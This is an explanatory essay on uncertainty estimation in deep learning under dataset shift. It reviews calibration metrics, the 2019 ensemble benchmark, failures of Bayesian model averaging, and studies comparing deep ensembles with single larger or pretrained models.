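# Do Large Pretrained Models Make Deep Ensembles and Bayesian Uncertainty Methods Unnecessary Under Dataset Shift?

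## What would it mean for ensembles and Bayesian methods to be unnecessary?

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning is the study of how far to trust the probabilities that a neural network attaches to its predictions. The problem is hardest under dataset shift, when the data a network receives in use differ from its training data. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately from different random starting weights and takes an equal average of their predictions. Bayesian methods average over many possible settings of one network's weights, counting the more probable settings more heavily. Both usually require more computation than a single ordinary network. Much of machine learning now starts from a large model already trained on a broad collection of images or text, and such models often give better probabilities under shift without any averaging. Whether they make the older methods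 unnecessary depends on what "unnecessary" means, which depends on how researchers define and score uncertainty.

### Probabilities and the ways data can shift

Take a network whose input is a photograph of a dog and whose output is a breed. Its last layer produces one score per breed, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

probability of breed k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

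Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for beagle, terrier and husky into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts beagle, and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.67. The formula doesn't guarantee that two-thirds of predictions with this confidence are right.

*PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a study of reliability in large pretrained models, uses dogs to distinguish three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label does not, as when a model trained on ordinary photographs is given a drawing of a dog. In subpopulation shift, the new inputs might still be photographs, but all show terriers. This can hurt performance even though no single photograph is unusual, because a network that is weak on terriers can score well overall while terriers are rare.

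In *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat data as a mixture of domains, such as regions or hospitals. They define subpopulation shift as a change in the proportions of these domains between training and test data, where every test domain also appears in training. In their satellite-image task, a model labelled land use correctly on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa.

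If the network has no coyote label, every answer it gives for a photograph of a coyote is wrong. Comparing confidence with accuracy is then pointless, but one can check whether confidence falls. Good behaviour on one kind of shift is weak evidence about another. Koh and colleagues point to models that withstand artificial image corruptions but fail on images from a new dataset.

### Scoring a predicted probability

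Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here are ten invented predictions from the breed classifier:

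| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 4 of 6 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.23, or about 0.16. If all ten predictions are put into one bin, the average confidence is 0.82, the accuracy is 0.70 and the ECE is only 0.12. The ECE therefore depends partly on how the predictions are binned. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) also point out this weakness in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

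Worse, a perfectly calibrated model can be useless. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark that did most to make ensembles the standard choice under shift, notes that a model can achieve perfect calibration by returning the overall label frequencies for every input. Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph shows a terrier, and 70% of the photographs do. A model that outputs "terrier, 0.7" every time has an ECE of zero, even though it ignores the photograph. A model that always picks the right answer with confidence 0.8 is clearly more useful, but its ECE is 0.2.

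Two other scores rank this pair correctly. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true label. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with the true label counted as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better for both. The constant model has an NLL of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.21 (averaged over the two labels); the useful model has 0.22 and 0.04. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. NLL penalizes confident errors very heavily, since a prediction that gives the true label a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6, while the Brier score barely changes with errors in the probabilities of rare events.

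Temperature scaling can correct confidence that is uniformly too high or too low, and it takes little computation. It divides every logit by one number, chosen on held-out data. With a temperature of 2, the beagle's 0.67 becomes 0.51 and beagle remains the prediction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats the method as a baseline partly because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends between models. But temperature scaling can fail once the data shift. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of models for satellite images, it helped on clean images, but under heavy cloud one group of models had an average ECE of 0.403 with it and 0.400 without it.

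Some uses depend more on the order of the confidences than on their exact values. In selective prediction, a system accepts its own prediction if the confidence is above some threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between maximizing coverage at a tolerable risk and minimizing risk at a fixed coverage. The gains can be large. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) counted a prediction on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, as correct if the true label was among the top five. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error of 2% at almost 60% coverage. But abstaining can also raise the error rate. In the table above, the error rate is 33% for the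 six most confident predictions, compared with 30% for all ten.

The usual test for coyotes is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which the system gives each image a suspicion score. The baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the largest softmax probability, with lower values counting as more suspicious. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen coyote gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen dog. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so even a system with a high AUROC still needs someone to decide what score should flag an image.

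### Averaging over networks and over weights

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. Train M networks, typically five, each from its own random starting weights and each on the whole training set in its own random order. Then average their probabilities:

p(y | x) = (1/M) × [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

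A deep ensemble averages the predictions of M networks, called its members. If one member gives a coyote photograph a 0.9 probability of being a husky and another gives it a 0.9 probability of being a German shepherd, the average of the two is at most 0.5 for either breed. An ensemble needs M times as much storage as one member, and M times as much compute for training and prediction.

Because NLL and the Brier score are convex, an ensemble's averaged prediction never scores worse on either than its members do on average. Beating that average is therefore a weak test of an ensemble. The serious test is to compare it with a single network that has more parameters than any one member.

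A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution p(w) over the weights w before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior p(w | D), which puts more probability on weights that fit the data and agree with the prior. The prediction is an average over all weights in proportion to the posterior, called the Bayesian model average:

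p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would mean 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and modern networks have millions or billions of weights. The posterior is also hard to describe with a simple formula, because very different settings of the weights can fit the same data, with poor settings in between. Practical methods therefore approximate it. A Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around one trained solution. Variational inference fits a distribution from a simpler family, and Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the possible weight settings. These methods typically make a prediction by averaging over a modest number of sampled weight settings.

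Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a deep ensemble belongs on this list. Its members reach different regions of good weights and so make different predictions, whereas many samples from a single region make largely the same ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, arguing that Bayesian averaging gradually selects one best model while an ensemble combines several. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the members share one architecture and one training set, so with enough data they too should converge on a single explanation.

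Their account also shows how ensembles and Bayesian methods could become unnecessary. Ordinary training in effect puts all the posterior probability on one setting of the weights, which makes almost no difference when every plausible setting gives nearly the same prediction. If pretraining brought a network to that state, averaging over settings would add little, but it would still add a lot if the plausible settings disagreed on shifted inputs.

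### What disagreement adds

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. Their uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance and learning more does not remove it. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is epistemic, as with the word, and can be removed here by checking a dictionary.

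An ensemble can help tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Suppose two members each estimate the probability that a photograph shows a terrier. On a badly blurred photograph, both give 0.5. On a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed, one gives 1 and the other gives 0. The average is 0.5 both times, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty subtracts the average entropy of the members from the entropy of the average. The entropy of the average is one bit for both photographs, so the blurred one gets 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the unfamiliar breed gets 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

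*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the subtraction only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer. Their disagreement is evidence of missing knowledge, but its value has to be tested on an actual decision.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

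Pretraining means training a model on a large, broad dataset before adapting it to a task. Fine-tuning continues the training on the task's data, which is often a far smaller set. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each adapted copy is as large as the original.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of that burden. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. The rank r is the dimension that B and A share. Training adjusts r × (inputs + outputs) numbers, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts inputs × outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8. At those sizes, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

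Hu and colleagues estimate that storing 100 adapted copies of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, takes about 354 gigabytes with LoRA and 35 terabytes without it. LoRA thus greatly reduces the storage needed for an ensemble of fine-tuned models, and a Bayesian method can confine its posterior to LoRA's small matrices. LoRA does not reduce the computation needed for prediction in the same way, because each member's correction affects the calculations inside the large model, so each member generally needs its own pass through it.

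### Three readings of "unnecessary"

"Unnecessary" could mean that a method has no advantage over a single model of similar accuracy. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) ask whether there is any reason to prefer an ensemble to a single larger model that performs about as well. Matching accuracy matters because more accurate classifiers tend to have better NLL and Brier scores anyway, so an ensemble that wins on those scores may just be a better classifier and no better at estimating uncertainty.

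The question can also be read as a comparison at equal compute. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods this way where possible, since much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes with M times the training compute. Wilson and Izmailov, who favour ensembles, concede that less compute-intensive Bayesian approximations around a single solution may be preferable at equal compute. The result can depend on whether the budget covers training, memory or the compute for each prediction. It can also depend on whether pretraining counts, since a team that downloads a pretrained model does not spend that compute itself.

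In the most demanding sense, ensembles and Bayesian methods are unnecessary only if a single model can support every decision that they support. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a system has to commit to an answer. It can matter when the system may decline to answer or choose which examples to have labelled next. Other tasks need a joint prediction, which is a probability for the labels of several inputs together. No single score covers all of these uses. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the expected loss after taking the best available action, so the right measure depends on the loss. For example, it is variance for squared error and entropy for logarithmic loss.

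Whether an ensemble is unnecessary can depend on whether models are compared at equal accuracy or at equal compute. Suppose an animal shelter wants breed labels for phone pictures, but its training data are studio portraits. An ensemble of five networks with 20 million parameters each reaches 88% accuracy on the phone pictures. A single model with 300 million parameters matches its accuracy, ECE and NLL, so at equal accuracy the ensemble is unnecessary. But if compute scales in proportion to parameters, the single model needs three times as much per picture. A version with 100 million parameters would use the same compute as the ensemble but reaches only 85% accuracy, with a worse NLL, so at equal compute the ensemble is still worth using.

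Now suppose the smaller model had matched the ensemble too, and the shelter can pay an expert to label 200 more pictures. The single model gives terrier 0.5 both to hopelessly blurred pictures and to sharp pictures of a rare breed. The ensemble's members disagree only about the rare breed, which is where the expert's time would do some good. The ensemble would then be unnecessary at equal accuracy and at equal compute, and still useful for choosing what to label. (Some single-network methods look for the same signal in a network's internal features, so even this would not prove that the shelter needs five networks.)

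"Large pretrained model" also combines two separate changes, which are adding parameters while keeping the data fixed and pretraining the same architecture on more data. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested only the first. On one small-image dataset, deeper and wider networks classified better but had higher ECE. Although this result is limited to the architectures of that time, it shows that calibration can get worse as networks get larger.

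The content of the pretraining data may matter as well as the amount. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models pretrained on satellite and other earth-observation data had an average ECE of 0.400 under heavy cloud, against 0.241 for general-purpose models. The specialist models were worse calibrated even though the images came from their own speciality, but the two groups may differ in more than their data, so the gap is only suggestive. When a large pretrained model beats an ensemble of small networks trained from scratch, we can't tell from that result alone how much of the advantage comes from the model's size and how much from its data.

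## Why did deep ensembles become the standard under dataset shift?

When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2016, Bayesian neural networks were the leading approach to uncertainty in deep learning, but they were slow to train and awkward to implement. An ensemble needed almost no new code, because each member is an ordinary network. The loss only had to be a proper scoring rule, and the usual choice, negative log-likelihood (NLL), already is one. Each member could also be trained on inputs slightly altered to raise its loss, but this helped only on some datasets.

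Older ensembles often trained each member on its own random resample of the training data, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. Random starting weights and a random order of examples made the members different enough. On ImageNet, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the NLL from 0.959 to 0.809. Going from five to ten lowered the NLL only to 0.789.

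Their bolder claim was that ensembles would be less certain about unfamiliar inputs. The members fit the same training data, so they should mostly agree on similar inputs, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. The researchers tested this by training networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and showing them letters. They mainly compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network at prediction time and averages the results of many passes. As the number of members grew, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose much faster than dropout's, and dropout remained almost certain about some letters. The members disagreed most about letters that looked unlike any digit. They agreed about the letter I, which looks like a 1, so an ensemble can miss an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

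Letters have no correct label among the digits, so this experiment could not test calibration. That required shifted data with known labels.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran such a test in 2019. They compared the plain softmax probabilities of one network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight. They also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they treat only the last layer as uncertain.

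The image experiments used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Applying 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. The table shows results across those versions. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of them reached or exceeded. The Brier scores here are sums over the labels, so the worst possible score is 2.

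| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
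| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run | not run |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Ensembles' calibration advantage was largest where calibration was most difficult. On CIFAR-10, their median ECE was no better than dropout's, and their lower-quartile ECE (0.031) was worse than temperature scaling's (0.022), but their upper-quartile ECE was much lower than either method's. Ensembles also had the highest accuracy under shift, which accounts for some of their lead in Brier score.

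Temperature scaling works well on ordinary test data and mildly corrupted images, but less well as corruption increases. It applies a single correction fitted to clean images, which is too small when heavier corruption makes the network more overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues also tested it on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, simulating shift by replacing category values at random. There, temperature scaling raised the median Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.385 to 0.391.

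The advertising data were also the hardest case for ensembles. Dropout overtook them on Brier score once more than 60% of the category values were random, and their median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's 0.097. Ensembles still had a much better median NLL, 0.552 against 0.788. On newsgroup posts, only the ensemble's predictions were consistently less certain for topics absent from training. Ensembles also did best on bacterial DNA that included unknown classes, but fewer than 65% of their predictions made with at least 0.9 confidence were right.

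Variational inference gave the best probabilities on heavily rotated or shifted MNIST digits, even though it had the lowest accuracy on clean ones. It did not scale well, and to make it work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to apply it to only some layers, remove a standard component of the network and tune the starting values carefully. On the advertising data, its Brier score was 0.512 at every quartile. A model that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would score about the same, since roughly a quarter of the examples are clicks.

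The computation an ensemble needs also looked manageable. Five members gave most of the gain, though larger ensembles of up to 50 members kept improving. In the image tests, dropout averaged its predictions over 128 passes per image and the ensemble over only ten, so extra computation at prediction time can't explain the ensemble's lead over dropout. The ensemble did take more computation to train, because it required ten full training runs.

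In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard", but add that the advantage narrows when the individual members are properly calibrated. The advantage also may not extend to every kind of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that make predictions about nodes in a graph, such as people in a social network. Ensembles of five networks gave little gain over a single network, both on ordinary test data and on the two datasets used to test shift.

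### Was the ensemble just bigger?

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble did better only because its ten networks have ten times as many parameters as one. On CIFAR-10, they trained plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters, the small pattern detectors in each convolutional layer. At medium and high shift, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

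This is good evidence that making the same network moderately wider does not reproduce the ensemble's gains. But the control was smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters doubles the inputs and outputs of most layers, so the control had roughly four times the parameters of the original network, compared with ten times for the ensemble. The control was also tested on only one dataset and one 20-layer design, and it didn't match the ensemble's accuracy on clean images. A deeper network, a better design or a much larger increase in size might still match the ensemble. Abe and colleagues later found that larger single models can match ensembles under shift.

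### Different starts lead to different functions

The benchmark showed that ensembles beat methods that in theory account for uncertainty more carefully, but not why. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) proposed an explanation based on the loss landscape, which is the training loss viewed as a surface over all possible weights. They hypothesized, as do Wilson and Izmailov, that networks trained from different starting weights reach different low regions of this surface, while common Bayesian approximations stay near one solution.

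To test this, they trained several networks from different initial weights. They also sampled new networks around each trained one in four ways, using random directions, dropout and two kinds of Gaussian distribution. They measured how often two networks predicted different labels. They divided this rate by the sampled network's error rate, because inaccurate networks tend to disagree more just by making more mistakes. For example, if two networks disagree on 12% of images and the sampled one has an error rate of 20%, the score is 0.6.

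Networks trained from separate initializations combined accuracy and disagreement better than networks from any of the four methods that sample around one solution. The gap was larger on harder datasets, with more powerful networks, and under shift. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers, the average divergence between predictions was 0.384 for separate initializations, compared with 0.034 to 0.155 for the sampling methods.

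Averaging can correct a confident mistake only if some of the networks don't share it. If five networks all give a corrupted image of a frog a 0.95 probability of being a cat, their average is still 0.95.

Ensemble members have to separate early in training. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work, which found that if copies of a network are split off after a certain early point and trained separately, they stay in the same low-loss region, even if they see the data in different orders. Ensemble members that share too much of their training may therefore be less varied.

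Fort and colleagues show that ensemble members differ more and that ensembles score better. Their results fit the idea that these differences improve the scores, but they didn't compare the ensembles with larger single networks of equal accuracy.

### Closer Bayesian inference can do worse

If Bayesian methods lost because their approximations were too local, a more faithful approximation should have closed the gap. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried this with little regard for cost. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the posterior and records where it is after each long slide. Given enough time, these positions are samples from the true posterior. On CIFAR-10 this took 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million passes through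 the training data, while an ordinary network needed 500 passes. Their accuracy results were:

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful Bayesian average, was the best method at classifying clean images and the worst at classifying corrupted ones. Langevin dynamics, a less exact random walk through the weights that takes little compute, did best on corrupted images, ahead of the ensemble. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was still better than the ensemble at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.85.

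In the same experiment, one long Hamiltonian run produced nearly as much variety in its predictions as several runs from different starts, even though a single run is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions. So one connected region can contain many different classifiers, and the local methods that Fort and colleagues tested may have explored too little of such a region.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data don't determine. Their simplest example uses MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value 0, and each unit in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels. The weight on a corner pixel is always multiplied by 0, so changing it has no effect on any training prediction, and its posterior is the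 same as its prior.

In the MNIST experiments, the prior for each weight was a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/100, so a typical corner weight in a sampled network is about 0.1 in size, with a random sign. Ordinary training instead looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, which for a corner weight is exactly 0, the peak of the prior. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pulls corner weights toward that value.

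Now suppose a corrupted test image has 100 corner pixels with the value 1. In the ordinary network, the weights on these pixels are 0, so the pixels add 100 × 0 = 0 to each first-layer unit. In a network sampled from the posterior, they add the sum of 100 random weights, each with variance 1/100, so the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √(100 × 1/100) = 1. This random amount differs from unit to unit, and the later layers process it as if it came from the digit.

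Averaging over many sampled networks does not remove the problem, because the units are not linear. In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel out. But a common type of unit outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the rest of the image contributes 0 to such a unit, its average output is about 0.4, because it passes on the positive random contributions and outputs 0 for the negative ones.

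The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs never varies in training. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights is left free, and it affects the output once noise makes the pixels unequal. This explains why noise was especially damaging. Shifting the image was not, at least for convolutional networks, because they look at small patches that a shift leaves intact. With a simple network on noisy MNIST digits, the Bayesian average was right 43.2% of the time, compared with 70.6% for a network trained the ordinary way. On clean digits, both were right about 98% of the time. A larger network on pixelated CIFAR-10 images showed a similar gap, 44% against 69%.

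Ensembles avoid this problem because each member comes from ordinary training with weight decay, which shrinks the corner weights toward zero. Without weight decay, those weights would stay at their random starting values, and an ensemble would presumably carry some of the same noise. The full posterior has more disagreement than an ensemble along these undetermined directions, and the extra disagreement is harmful, which qualifies the idea that disagreement makes ensembles robust.

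Much of this failure comes from the prior, so it is not a reason to give up on Bayesian averaging. A prior that treats every weight alike implies that corner pixels might matter as much as central ones. Izmailov and colleagues replaced it with one that keeps weights small along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. The Bayesian average then became competitive with ensembles on many of the corruptions, but it still did worse than a single ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

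## Can one larger model replace an ensemble of smaller ones?

In 2022 Abe and colleagues tested whether a single network as accurate as an ensemble would do just as well under shift, a question the 2019 benchmark had left open. Earlier researchers had credited disagreement between an ensemble's members with better uncertainty estimates on shifted data and more robustness to shift. If they were right, an ensemble should keep some advantage over a single network of equal accuracy, because a single network has no members to disagree.

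The study used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and prioritized natural shifts over artificial corruptions. CIFAR-10.1 is a second test set that other researchers collected by following the CIFAR-10 procedure, and ImageNetV2 is its counterpart for ImageNet. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but its shifted images are ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. Networks tend to lose accuracy on all three.

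### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

Abe and colleagues first separated disagreement from the uncertainty that each member has on its own. Let pᵢ be the probability that a member gives to label i. They measured uncertainty as

U = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

which is 0 when one label has all the probability and largest when the labels share it equally. Let E stand for the average over members. The ensemble gives label i the probability E[pᵢ], and the variance of pᵢ across members is E[pᵢ²] − (E[pᵢ])². Subtracting and adding ΣE[pᵢ²] gives

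U(ensemble) = 1 − Σᵢ (E[pᵢ])²
= (1 − Σᵢ E[pᵢ²]) + Σᵢ (E[pᵢ²] − (E[pᵢ])²)
= average member uncertainty + variance across members

Here is the calculation for two members and two labels, with the Brier score summed over the labels:

| | Label A | Label B | Uncertainty U | Brier score if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the members' scores | | | 0.34 | 0.26 |
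| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Each probability lies 0.2 from its average, so the variance is 0.04 per label and 0.08 in total, and 0.42 = 0.08 + 0.34. The ensemble's Brier score is also 0.08 better than the members' average. If B is the true label, the two Brier scores are 1.06 and 0.98, and the difference is again 0.08. So the variance on an image is exactly the improvement in Brier score that averaging brings there, whatever the right answer is. (The main text of the paper prints this difference with its sign reversed, but the derivation in the appendix has it right.)

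### Do members disagree more on shifted images?

Ensemble members disagree more on shifted images overall, as Fort and colleagues had found. But disagreement tends to rise with each member's own uncertainty, which is also higher on shifted images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared images with the same average member uncertainty. Suppose this average is 0.34 for both an image from CIFAR-10 and one from the shifted dataset, CINIC-10. If disagreement were a separate sign of shift, the variance among members' predictions would usually be higher for the CINIC-10 image, perhaps 0.12 instead of 0.08.

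The comparison covered ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. At a given level of member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on ordinary and shifted images. For most combinations of network and dataset, the difference was a few percent or statistically insignificant. Some artificial corruptions produced exceptions, such as the heaviest Gaussian noise for one DenseNet ensemble, but these followed no consistent pattern across networks.

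An exact Bayesian method can behave differently from an ensemble. To illustrate this, Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a regression model whose posterior has an exact formula, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even at the same level of noise. They conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior and advise caution in reading an ensemble's variance as epistemic uncertainty and the rest of its uncertainty as aleatoric.

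The result means that disagreement adds little to what the members' own probabilities already show about these shifts, though it may still be related to shift. The result also covers only averages over whole test sets of images from known classes, so disagreement could still be a useful signal for rare images or unknown classes.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) directly tests the detection of unfamiliar inputs, using convolutional networks at ImageNet scale. There too, disagreement among ensemble members was not a reliable sign of shift, yet ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than single models. The paper's explanation is that members make different mistakes about which images are unfamiliar and averaging cancels some of them, which would make the gain an ordinary benefit of combining imperfect detectors. Detection improved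 further when the ensemble averaged a score designed for the task.

### Do the two approaches improve the same images?

An ensemble and a larger network could have the same average score and still succeed on different images. To check, Abe and colleagues took one ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, as a baseline. For every test image they calculated how much the Brier score improved with an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, and how much it improved with one wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. The two alternatives were very closely matched:

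| | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 | Brier score, CIFAR-10 | Brier score, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18s | 94.26% | 86.10% | 0.084 | 0.210 |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28% | 86.26% | 0.084 | 0.210 |

The improvement from ensembling on each image correlated with the improvement from using a larger model, at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. An ensemble's expected improvement on an image equals the variance of its members' predictions for that image, so Abe and colleagues infer that the members' disagreement can be used to estimate how much a larger model would help.

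These correlations look stronger than they are, because both improvements are measured against the same baseline. When the baseline network does very badly on an image, almost any better model gains a lot. Even if the three models' scores were independent and had equal variance, the two improvements would have a correlation of 0.5.

The controls are more informative. Abe and colleagues made the same comparison between two single networks of similar performance, and between two ensembles. The patterns of improvement did not differ significantly from the pattern for an ensemble paired with a single network. They found the same when they repeated the study with CINIC-10 as the shifted data and an ensemble of VGG-11s, an older design. These results don't prove that no difference exists, but they show no sign of a class of images that only ensembles get right.

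### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on shifted data too, and their results often fall along a line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes ordinary improvement from effective robustness, which means doing better on shifted data than a model's in-distribution performance predicts. Suppose that single networks with 6% error on the original test set typically have 15% error on a new one, and that those with 5% typically have 13%. An ensemble that goes from 6% to 5% on the original set and from 15% to 13% on the new one has improved on both, but it would need an error below 13% on the new set to be effectively robust.

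Abe and colleagues extended this test from error to NLL, the Brier score and calibration. On ImageNet and ImageNetV2, they plotted 93 results for single models and 274 for ensembles. One straight line accounted for about 99% of the variation in error, and for about as much of the variation in NLL and Brier score. The ensembles fell on the same line as their members, but further along it.

They also built ensembles from different architectures, choosing four networks at random from a group with similar accuracy. These mixed ensembles followed the same trend, as did implicit ensembles such as Monte Carlo dropout and MIMO, which imitate several networks inside one. MIMO trains one network to handle several inputs at once, so that it contains several partly independent predictors.

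The evidence on calibration is weaker. In-distribution ECE barely predicts ECE under shift, so there is no clear linear trend against which to judge ensembles. Abe and colleagues used a related measure, the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin. On ImageNet, a linear fit explained only 11% of its variation because the networks split into two groups. Ensembles did no better than single models with similar in-distribution values, but this comparison is looser than the one for error. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had somewhat better ECE than the single-model trend would suggest. This exception did not recur on the other two natural shifts, but it is relevant because the 2019 benchmark used ECE to show the calibration advantage of ensembles.

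The regression tables for CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 are identical to the last digit, presumably because of a copying error, so the ImageNet figures are safer to rely on.

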